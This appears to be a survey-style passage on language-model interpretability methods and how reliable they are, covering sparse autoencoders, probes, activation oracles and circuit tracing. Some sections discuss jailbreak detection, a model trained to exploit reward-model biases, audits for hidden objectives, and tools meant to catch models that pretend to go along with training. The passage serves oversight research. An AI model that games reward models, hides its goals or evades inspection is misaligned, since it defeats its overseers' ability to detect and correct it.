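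The number of directions, which researchers choose in advance, also affects what a dictionary learns. If texts about France, law and French law are equally common, a dictionary with two directions can use one for France and one for law. Adding a third direction for French law, diagonal between the other two, can lower the total sparsity penalty from 4 to 3.41. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more combinations of concepts rather than more of the concepts the model uses.

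The form of the penalty also affects the result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed in 2025 that penalising the average number of active features still allows a few features to be active on a large share of tokens, as long as the others are rarely active. These high-frequency features often made no sense to a reader. Adding a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency removed most of them and only slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy.

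An SAE's features still have no names after training. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) finds and names features in separate steps for CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It trained an SAE on unlabelled images, then matched each feature's direction to words from a large vocabulary, so a concept missing from the vocabulary could not get its proper name. Language models can also write descriptions of SAE features, but these can be wrong even when the feature is good. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that detected Italian subjects almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.989, but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

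### Models that describe activations in words

A newer group of techniques skips the dictionary and trains a language model to talk about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with extra training to answer questions about its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this statement true?". After the second layer, they add the activation $v$ from the original model to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

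$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle then answers in ordinary text.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as what tone it had been told to use. Others came from seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions. The rest needed no labels, because the task was to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the position the activations came from. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained on 60% token prediction did better on most tests than one trained only on questions with known answers.

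The oracles could answer some questions very different from those they were trained on. One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used the models' internals. It also often guessed wrong and gave answers even when it had little evidence, since it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

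A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gets rid of the questions. It consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, writes a description $z$ of an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\big]$$

where AR is the reconstructor and the average runs over activations and the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them. The structure is that of an SAE, except that a few paragraphs of English take the place of the list of active features. The finished NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

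The paper calls the method unsupervised, and the loss contains no labels. But the loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The readability comes from an earlier stage. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both halves of the NLA on these descriptions. In early experiments without this stage, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

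In effect, the initial stage replaced human labels with one language model's guesses about what goes on inside language models. This stage alone typically recovered 30 to 40% of the variance, about half of the final figure, and its style of short paragraphs with headings lasted through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

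### When the researcher knows what to look for

Researchers might expect supervised techniques to work better when they already know the concept they are looking for, and unsupervised ones to work better when they don't. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reported a test of the first half of this expectation, in a setting they had hoped would suit SAEs. The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, even when a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) disguises the request. They reasoned that an ordinary probe, which can draw on the whole activation, might pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features would have less opportunity to do so, and might therefore handle unfamiliar prompts better.

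The experiment used layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with one of four jailbreaks. Others had additions that made them harmless, such as an instruction only to count the words. The 3,850 examples for the unfamiliar test came from different datasets and included two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

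The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature did much worse in the original SAEs, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. Probes on 5 to 20 SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. This was partly because the SAEs had lost information. A linear probe on their reconstructions of the activations scored 0.002 lower than one on the original activations for familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones.

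The ordinary probe was almost perfect, so the SAEs could at best have matched it. The experiment was also slightly unfair to the SAEs, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove accidental patterns from the data, which helped the ordinary probe too. Still, the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage on this kind of task. It gave SAE research a lower priority because of this result and similar ones from other groups.

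Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage more widely, across 113 classification datasets with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each dataset, they selected the SAE features (usually 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. Although the SAE itself is trained without labels, these probes are a supervised technique because they use labels both to choose the features and to weight them.

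The researchers compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks on the raw activations. They tested whether a practitioner who tries every available method on validation data and uses the winner would do better on new data if SAE probes were among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples and by making one class as rare as 5%. SAE probes still brought no improvement on average. They also did not beat plain logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong, or on eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

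Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text, rather than its activation on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method helped. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used the whole text. But the ordinary methods were still using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and allowed both kinds of probe to use either the whole text or the last token, they found that SAE probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

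More than half of the apparent gain therefore depended on a weak baseline. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accepts this explanation for that study but warns against using it to explain every disagreement between papers, because they also differ in their features, classifiers and tasks. For example, another group found SAE probes better on safety-related data but compared them only with single-token probes.

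The expectation about known concepts has held up well so far. Probes also beat SAE features in AxBench's detection test, and the expectation seems to hold for activation oracles too. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles given extra training on specific tasks consistently failed to outperform simple linear probes. Earlier results had made oracles look even worse than they were on questions of this kind. One oracle detected sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "No". Its AUROC was 0.83 because it still tended to score "Yes" higher when sycophancy was present.

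### Missing concepts and misleading labels

One of the eight shifted datasets in the work of Kantamneni and colleagues shows how a dictionary can fail. A single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active on English and inactive on French. "Mentions of living rooms" described the English examples fairly, but the feature was narrower than the concept the researchers wanted.

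Splitting can also leave gaps in a feature that looks general. In a variant of the earlier example, the first neuron represents animals and the second represents dogs. Every text about dogs is also about animals, so activations are either (1, 0) or (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs both exactly and has a lower sparsity penalty than one with separate directions for animals and dogs. Its "animal" feature is active on texts about cats and horses but inactive on texts about dogs, because the diagonal feature already covers them. Researchers call this feature absorption, and Smith and colleagues list it among the known defects of SAEs. A detector built on the "animal" feature would miss every text about dogs, and looking at the texts that activate the feature most would not reveal the problem.

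A dictionary may also have no feature for the concept. When Smith and colleagues couldn't find a good feature for harmful intent, they suspected a mixture of causes. One possibility was that the model doesn't treat harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no such feature, and the linear probe might have succeeded by combining many other features. Another was that the model represents harmful intent in a way that the SAE failed to learn. The near-perfect linear probe shows that the information was present in the model, so a missing feature is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept.

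Probes fail differently, by learning something that is only correlated with the label. In an early version of the DeepMind data, all the harmful examples were instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a probe could have gained accuracy by detecting question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and a feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. Ordinary test data contains the same accidental correlation as the training data, so a high test score doesn't rule out this failure. The researcher has to suspect the correlation and test the probe on examples where it doesn't hold.

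Linear probes and SAEs can both fail on combinations of concepts that were absent from their training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found this by withholding certain combinations during training on artificial data in which many concepts share a smaller number of dimensions.

A two-dimensional example shows how this might happen. Let France be (1, 0), law be (0, 1) and cooking be (0.71, 0.71). If every training example contains only one concept, a probe for cooking can add the two coordinates and use a threshold of 1.2, since France and law each give 1 and cooking gives about 1.41. A text about French law has the activation (1, 1), whose coordinates add up to 2, so the probe wrongly detects cooking. An SAE that has learned the same three directions also activates cooking, because reconstructing (1, 1) with the diagonal alone gives the smallest sparsity penalty. Collisions this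 severe are less likely in real models, which have far more dimensions.

### Looking for something unexpected

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) points out that the negative results come from detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept. When someone audits a model for unknown biases, or looks for unknown predictors of disease in health data, the method has to find the concept. SAEs could still be the right tool for this kind of discovery even if they are poor at detection and steering.

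The flawed datasets offer some support. Smith and colleagues found the question marks by listing the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and they weren't sure they would have noticed them with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. The sentences where the two differed often did look ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the majority vote differed from about 25% of the original labels.

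But Kantamneni and colleagues then made the same discoveries without SAEs. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it was most active on punctuation. They grant that SAEs are more convenient, because tools for browsing features already exist, and that a dictionary can separate several patterns that a single classifier would mix together. They also found each flaw with SAEs first, and it is easier to show that a simpler method can confirm a discovery than to show that someone would have made the discovery with it. Still, in all of these cases the researchers started from a labelled dataset, so the search was not completely open.

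Anthropic's work on NLAs provides a stronger case. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions already suggested, before the user's message mentioned vodka, that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't prevent the Russian reply. In transcripts with four other languages, the descriptions also named the eventual language long before the model used it.

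This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They doubt that questioning a supervised technique would have led them to these examples. They also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a question. When asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an activation oracle might answer yes because the question makes it plausible.

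Supervised techniques can also find surprises. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and asked it the open question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?". From the answers, an automated investigator could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. This did as well as an existing technique that had to be tuned for each task. The oracle had been trained on many labelled answers, but none about fine-tuned models. Training without labels doesn't guarantee discoveries either. In Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, SAEs didn't help reliably, although NLAs did. Discovery may depend more on how specific the user's question is than on how much labelled data was used to train the technique.

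Many open-ended descriptions are wrong. NLA descriptions regularly contain false claims about the text the model has just read, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Repetition also helps identify correct answers from oracles. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues got the right word 46.6% of the time from single answers. When they sampled ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced a usable answer.

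## How much of a model's behaviour an interpretation covers

The scope of an interpretation can mean the inputs it covers, the part of the model it covers, or the range of models on which its method works. These vary independently. LIME explains one prediction and treats the model as a single unit, but it works on any model whose outputs a researcher can observe. A linear probe may cover thousands of texts, but it reads only one layer and needs access to that layer's activations.

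### Inputs, parts and models

An interpretation may cover a model's behaviour on a single sentence, on a group of inputs such as all additions of two small numbers, or on a whole distribution, such as everything people type into a chatbot. The usual labels, "local" and "global", describe only the two ends of this range.

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) divides the parts of a model that can be interpreted into weights, neurons, subnetworks and latent representations (patterns of activation across many neurons). To find the weights that matter for one task, a researcher can train a mask that disables as many weights as possible without hurting performance on that task. To study a neuron that seems to detect dogs, the researcher can disable it and check whether the model gets worse at recognising dogs. Progress on one kind of part doesn't always help with another. Removing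 most of a network's weights makes the connections between neurons easier to follow, but one study in the survey found that the individual neurons were no easier to interpret afterwards.

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, treat the range of models a method applies to as a separate axis of classification. Model-agnostic methods such as LIME need only inputs and outputs, while model-specific ones need gradients or activations. Søgaard, one of the co-authors, had earlier criticised this distinction in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), asking where to put a method that works on every known model but not on every possible one. A new architecture could make a model-agnostic method model-specific.

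A method can also work on a new model even if its results from earlier models don't apply. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for tracing circuits in popular open-weights models, which anyone can download. But the method relies on a dictionary of features trained to imitate one particular model, so a circuit found in one model is at most a hint about what another model does.

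### Two definitions of local and global

Most authors define local and global by what the explanation describes. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), for example, also call them prediction-level and dataset-level interpretation in *Interpretable machine learning*. Søgaard found that existing taxonomies often classified the same method differently, so he defines the terms by how a method produces its explanations. In his definition, a method is global if and only if it includes a step that fits parameters to a sample of data by minimising an objective. All other methods are local.

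Whether concept activation vectors count as local or global depends on the definition. A researcher collects a model's activations on, for example, pictures with and without stripes, and trains a linear probe to tell them apart. The probe's weights give a direction for "striped". The researcher can then measure how much the model's "zebra" score for one picture of a zebra would rise if the activation moved slightly in that direction. By the usual definition, this measurement is local because it concerns one picture, though measurements from many pictures can be combined into a global result. By Søgaard's definition, the method is global either way because the direction comes from a sample and depends on that sample being representative.

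LIME is local by both definitions when it explains one prediction. Its developers also suggested combining explanations of many inputs to describe the whole model, so one taxonomy lists it as both local and global. It is still local by Søgaard's definition, however many explanations a researcher combines, because each explanation needs only one input.

Taken literally, his rule seems to classify LIME as global, since LIME does fit parameters, the coefficients of its small linear model. LIME counts as local only because it fits them to altered copies of a single input. The definition works if "sample" means a sample of real inputs.

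Whether a method learns from a sample matters because it may fail on inputs unlike that sample. Suppose the explanation of a model $f$ is a simpler model $f'$ that imitates it. Søgaard points out that standard learning theory then applies, and that such a method can at best be "epsilon-faithful", where epsilon is the expected loss:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), f'(x))\big]$$

This is an average, and it holds only for inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as the sample. He adds that local methods can't be unfaithful in this sense, because they only compute quantities that people may then misinterpret. That is reasonable for a gradient but less so for LIME, whose linear model can fit the altered copies badly.

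One of the two definitions seems to concern which inputs a result describes, and the other which inputs the method learned from. For example, a probe's score for one sentence describes only that sentence but depends on every text in the training set.

### Explaining one prediction

Integrated gradients, a local method by both definitions, is easiest to follow on a function with two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$. Suppose the researcher wants to explain the output at (3, 2), which is 6, with (0, 0) as the baseline. The path between them consists of the points $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $2\alpha$ along this path, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, or $3\alpha$. Multiplying each average gradient by the total change in that input gives the scores:

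$$\text{IG}_1 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha \, d\alpha = 3$$

The scores add up to 6, as they should. In a real network the researcher can't solve the integral exactly, so she computes gradients at evenly spaced points on the path and averages those gradients.

With (3, 0) as the baseline, only the second input changes along the path. Its gradient is always 3, so the scores are 0 and 6. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same function at (1, 1) to show that two baselines can give different answers without either being wrong. The baseline (0, 0) splits the credit for the interaction evenly, while (1, 0) gives all of it to the second input, because only that input changes.

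Even a local explanation involves inputs other than the one it explains. If two features always change together in real data, a baseline that changes only one of them creates an input that never occurs, and the score partly reflects how the model behaves on that input.

### Why averages can mislead

Averaging local explanations into a global one can hide the effects of inputs that matter. The plain gradient of $x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$. It is (2, 3) at the point (3, 2), where increasing either input raises the output, and (−2, −3) at the point (−3, −2), where increasing either input lowers it. The average over these two points is (0, 0), as it is over any set of inputs that is symmetric around zero. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that neither input matters.

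Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) does better on these two points, because both scores are 3 at each. But at (3, −2) and (−3, 2) both scores are −3, so the average over all four points is again zero.

Averaging the sizes of the gradients and ignoring their signs gives (2, 3), which shows that both inputs matter. But the function $2x_1 + 3x_2$, in which each input has the same effect whatever the other one is, gives the same result, so the average does not reveal the interaction between the inputs. Murdoch and colleagues say that interactions are why a feature's importance can differ from one example to the next, and that prediction-level results can sometimes be combined into dataset-level insights. Søgaard is more confident and holds that local methods can always characterise a model globally on a representative sample. One can always compute such a summary, but it may leave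 out what a reader most needs to know.

To build a global surrogate, the researcher trains a simple model to imitate the complicated one across a dataset, then studies the simple model instead of averaging explanations. For the four points (±3, ±2), the outputs of $x_1x_2$ are 6 when the signs match and −6 when they differ. The best linear surrogate predicts 0 everywhere, which also suggests that neither input matters. But it is wrong by 6 at every point, so the researcher can see that it has failed.

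That warning disappears if the dataset contains only (3, 2) and (−3, −2). The output is 6 at both points, so a surrogate that always predicts 6 has no error. It still implies that neither input matters, and at (3, −2) it predicts 6 when the true output is −6. A global explanation can therefore fit its sample perfectly and still be completely wrong on an input outside the sample.

### A dictionary for all prompts and a graph for one

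Anthropic's circuit tracing shows how a global method and a local one can work together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it has a large dictionary of features that are rarely active, but it learns to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that contain its neurons. An encoder computes feature activations $a^\ell$ from the activations $x^\ell$ that the MLP in layer $\ell$ receives, and decoders combine features from that layer and all earlier ones to estimate the MLP's output:

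$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^k$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. If $y^\ell$ is the MLP's true output, training minimises

$$L = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\, a^\ell_i\big)$$

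where $W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}$ contains all of a feature's decoder weights and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The first sum is the error of the imitation and the second is the sparsity penalty. Because tanh never exceeds 1, a feature's penalty levels off as its activation grows, so the total is closer to a count of active features than the L1 penalty is.

The transcoder is global by either definition, because researchers fit it to a broad sample of text and it can process any input. Replacing all the MLPs with it produces a "replacement model". For an 18-layer research model, a replacement model built with a 10-million-feature transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so this figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

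To study a particular prompt, they adjust the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and copy the attention patterns from the original run. They compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation can be exact at that point but drift away elsewhere. The attribution graph describes this adjusted model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible outputs, and the strength of a connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

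$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's activation on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence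 of an intermediate step on that prompt, though the model might rely mainly on the shortcut when a question is more familiar.

An attribution graph is thus local in the usual sense, although the dictionary behind it is global. Dhar and colleagues list circuit tracing as global, citing earlier work on circuits, but that label doesn't fit attribution graphs even by Dhar and colleagues' own definition.

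The transcoder also has weights between features. These are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could provide a map of the whole model, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to understand. Many are due to interference, meaning that they connect features but play no useful role. When the researchers looked only at the 10,000 sums $a + b$ with both numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them, most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 fed into features for answers ending in 5. This result covers much more than one prompt but only a small part of what the model can do.

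### How far the results carry

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is rough because they chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying. They call their published cases a biased sample and present them as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts. In one case, features for a possible rhyme were active before the model began writing the line that would end with it. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. The feature dictionary may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may not always plan its rhymes.

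Some failures follow from the design. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they do not show why the model moves information from one token to another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked its answer, "B", to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

A feature's name can also make it look more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". If the model had one feature for saying "during", that feature should have been active on all twelve, but no feature was. Larger dictionaries seemed to contain narrower features of this kind. Researchers often group related features by hand to compensate, but this grouping makes it hard to check whether the model uses the same mechanism on different prompts.

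Steering raises a similar problem, because researchers compute a vector from many examples and then apply it to one input at a time. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured its effect on each input separately. Their questions had two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour of interest. They defined the model's propensity for the behaviour as the difference between the scores (logits) it gave the two answers:

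$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

They then added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the resulting values of $m$. The slope of the line is the "steerability". A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For every behaviour, the slope varied widely between inputs and was sometimes negative. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half the inputs. An average would hide this, as it did for the gradients of $x_1x_2$. If half the inputs had a slope of 1 and the other half −0.6, the average would be 0.2, so the vector would look weak but effective.

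Part of the variation came from the question format. On some datasets steering worked better when the desired answer was option A, and on others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors. This bias explained a large share of the variation for some behaviours but left most of it unexplained for others.

Tan and colleagues also tested vectors on prompts other than the ones they came from, including prompts that told the model to suppress the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, but their effect was weaker on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem in practice because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

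These were small models by current standards, and multiple-choice answers are only a rough guide to how a model writes. Later work has looked for ways to predict when steering will be reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that one useful predictor is how closely the training examples agree with one another. Each example gives a difference $d_i$ between an activation with the behaviour and one without it, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Their directional agreement is

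$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

If two examples both give (1, 0), the agreement is 1. If one gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the agreement falls to 0.71 because that average matches neither example exactly. Steering was also more reliable when the activations with and without the behaviour formed clearly separate groups. Both checks use only the training activations, so a researcher can run them before steering the model.

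### Why rare inputs matter for safety

For many purposes, an interpretation that holds on most inputs is good enough. It may not be enough for safety, because a model may behave dangerously only on rare inputs, such as a request disguised in an unusual way or a situation nobody thought to test. An explanation that is right on 9,999 out of 10,000 inputs is 99.99% accurate, even if the remaining input is the only one on which the model does something dangerous.

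Rare inputs are also where methods that learn from a sample are most likely to fail. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, written in scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, but they couldn't trace why, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and have no interpretation. This was unsurprising, since the prompt was very unlike ordinary text. They add that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, and could be very inaccurate on other inputs.

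Räuker and colleagues make the same point about methods that use a dataset to find what neurons respond to, since the results depend on how diverse the examples are and how good the labels are. One alternative is to adjust an artificial input until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible, which can reveal responses to things the dataset doesn't contain. But these inputs can be hard to interpret, and one study in their survey found that natural examples sometimes helped people predict a neuron's responses better.

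Local methods don't need a representative sample, but they can explain a rare behaviour only if someone already has an input that triggers it. They may help explain an incident after it happens but give no warning of one that no test has triggered. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues thought it quite likely that their method would miss safety-relevant computations. They would count finding no problems in a model as only modest evidence that it was safe, far short of a guarantee about its worst behaviour.

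The cause of a rare behaviour is sometimes easier to find than the behaviour itself. The same team studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and another favoured an extra rhyme after a poem. The model showed these behaviours only in suitable contexts, but features related to the biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. In one test, suppressing these features reduced the model's probability of starting an extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

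An auditor could therefore have seen these features on ordinary prompts, without first finding one that triggered the behaviour. But the features explained only part of the behaviour. When the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, other features that were active in recipes generally contributed most. The researchers also already knew which biases the model had learned, so it is unclear from this case whether someone without that knowledge would have recognised what the features meant.

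## How strong the evidence for an interpretation is

Confidence is the least settled of the five axes because people use the word to mean different things. Suppose a company runs a probe that detects harmful requests. A researcher may be confident that the probe reads the model's representation of harmful intent, which is a claim about faithfulness. An operator may be confident in the alarms because the probe seldom makes mistakes. A safety team may want assurance that it will catch every harmful request.

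Each kind of confidence can exist without the others. A probe that responds to question marks instead of the intended concept may still make few errors if the two also occur together in the test data. A probe that reads the right representation may raise so many false alarms that operators start ignoring them. Either probe may work on almost every prompt but fail on an untried jailbreak.

### Error rates when bad cases are rare

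Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad cases, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and 1 case in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are bad and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and 1% of those is 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are right, or about 8.7%. In general, if $t$ is the share of bad cases that the detector catches, $f$ the share of harmless cases that it flags and $b$ the share of all cases that are bad, then

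$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The detector is still useful because a flagged case is about 87 times as likely to be bad as a random one. That may justify a human review but hardly an automatic ban. Catching every bad case would raise the share of flagged cases that are bad only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Requiring a second detector with the original error rates to agree would raise it to 90% if the two made their mistakes independently, but two probes trained on the same examples probably wouldn't.

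AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common bad cases are. The DeepMind probe for harmful intent scored an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, but an operator can't work out from that score alone how many flags would be right in a product where nearly every request is harmless.

### Claims about one part and claims about the whole model

An error rate measured on a sample also can't show whether a model has a dangerous property that no test has triggered. A 2022 "tech tree" of transparency research starts from this problem. It uses "best-case" for understanding a part of the model that researchers have picked, and "worst-case" for answering questions about the entire model. For example, a researcher can check that a particular neuron detects cats by studying that neuron, but to check that no neuron detects cats, she has to rule out all of them. One commenter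 suggested the names "partial" and "comprehensive" instead, which seem clearer because "best-case" here doesn't refer to favourable inputs.

The tree has eight levels. The first three are best-case: understanding parts of a finished model, understanding how training produced them, and building tools that keep working when developers train a model to satisfy them. The third is difficult because if a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, training until the indication disappears might remove the goal or might only hide it from the tool. The next three levels require the same abilities in the worst case, but only for models that aren't trying to evade inspection. The top two levels drop that restriction and require tools that can detect a model that is only pretending to go along with its training, and tools that developers can use to train the deception away.

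A tool that works only on honest models is hard to rely on unless its user already knows that the model is honest. The tree's author hoped to get around this problem by using such tools early, to prevent some precondition of deception from developing. In 2022 the author saw few results at the worst-case levels and essentially none on tools that survive training. Even best-case claims have proved hard to establish.

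### A ladder of evidence

The evidence that an interpretation is faithful comes in several strengths.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The interpretation looks plausible | An account that no person can make sense of | Coincidence and wishful reading |
| It beats a random baseline | A score that the method would get without learning anything | A pattern in the data that the model doesn't use |
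| It predicts held-out cases | A description that fits only the examples behind it | A property that merely accompanies the real cause |
| An intervention has the predicted effect | Information that is present but has no influence | A rival explanation, or an effect that the intervention itself created |
| The method recovers a planted answer | A method that fails even when the answer is known | Differences between the test and real models |
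| The interpretation yields a proved bound | Any performance below the bound | Whether the proved property is the one that matters |

The order is only approximate, and success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the levels below it. An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect and still do no better than a random baseline.

### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

An SAE can have convincing features, such as one that activates on ten different texts about baseball, even when the network it was trained on has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested SAEs on transformers with random weights, in a range of sizes from the Pythia family of language models. In many settings, these SAEs got reconstruction and automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. A likely reason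 is that text has structure of its own, and even a random network preserves some of it. For example, the word "baseball" still gets its own vector, so an SAE can still have a baseball feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and instead randomised part of the SAE, using three baselines. A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to activate each feature. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, which largely determine which texts activate a feature, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder's directions. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

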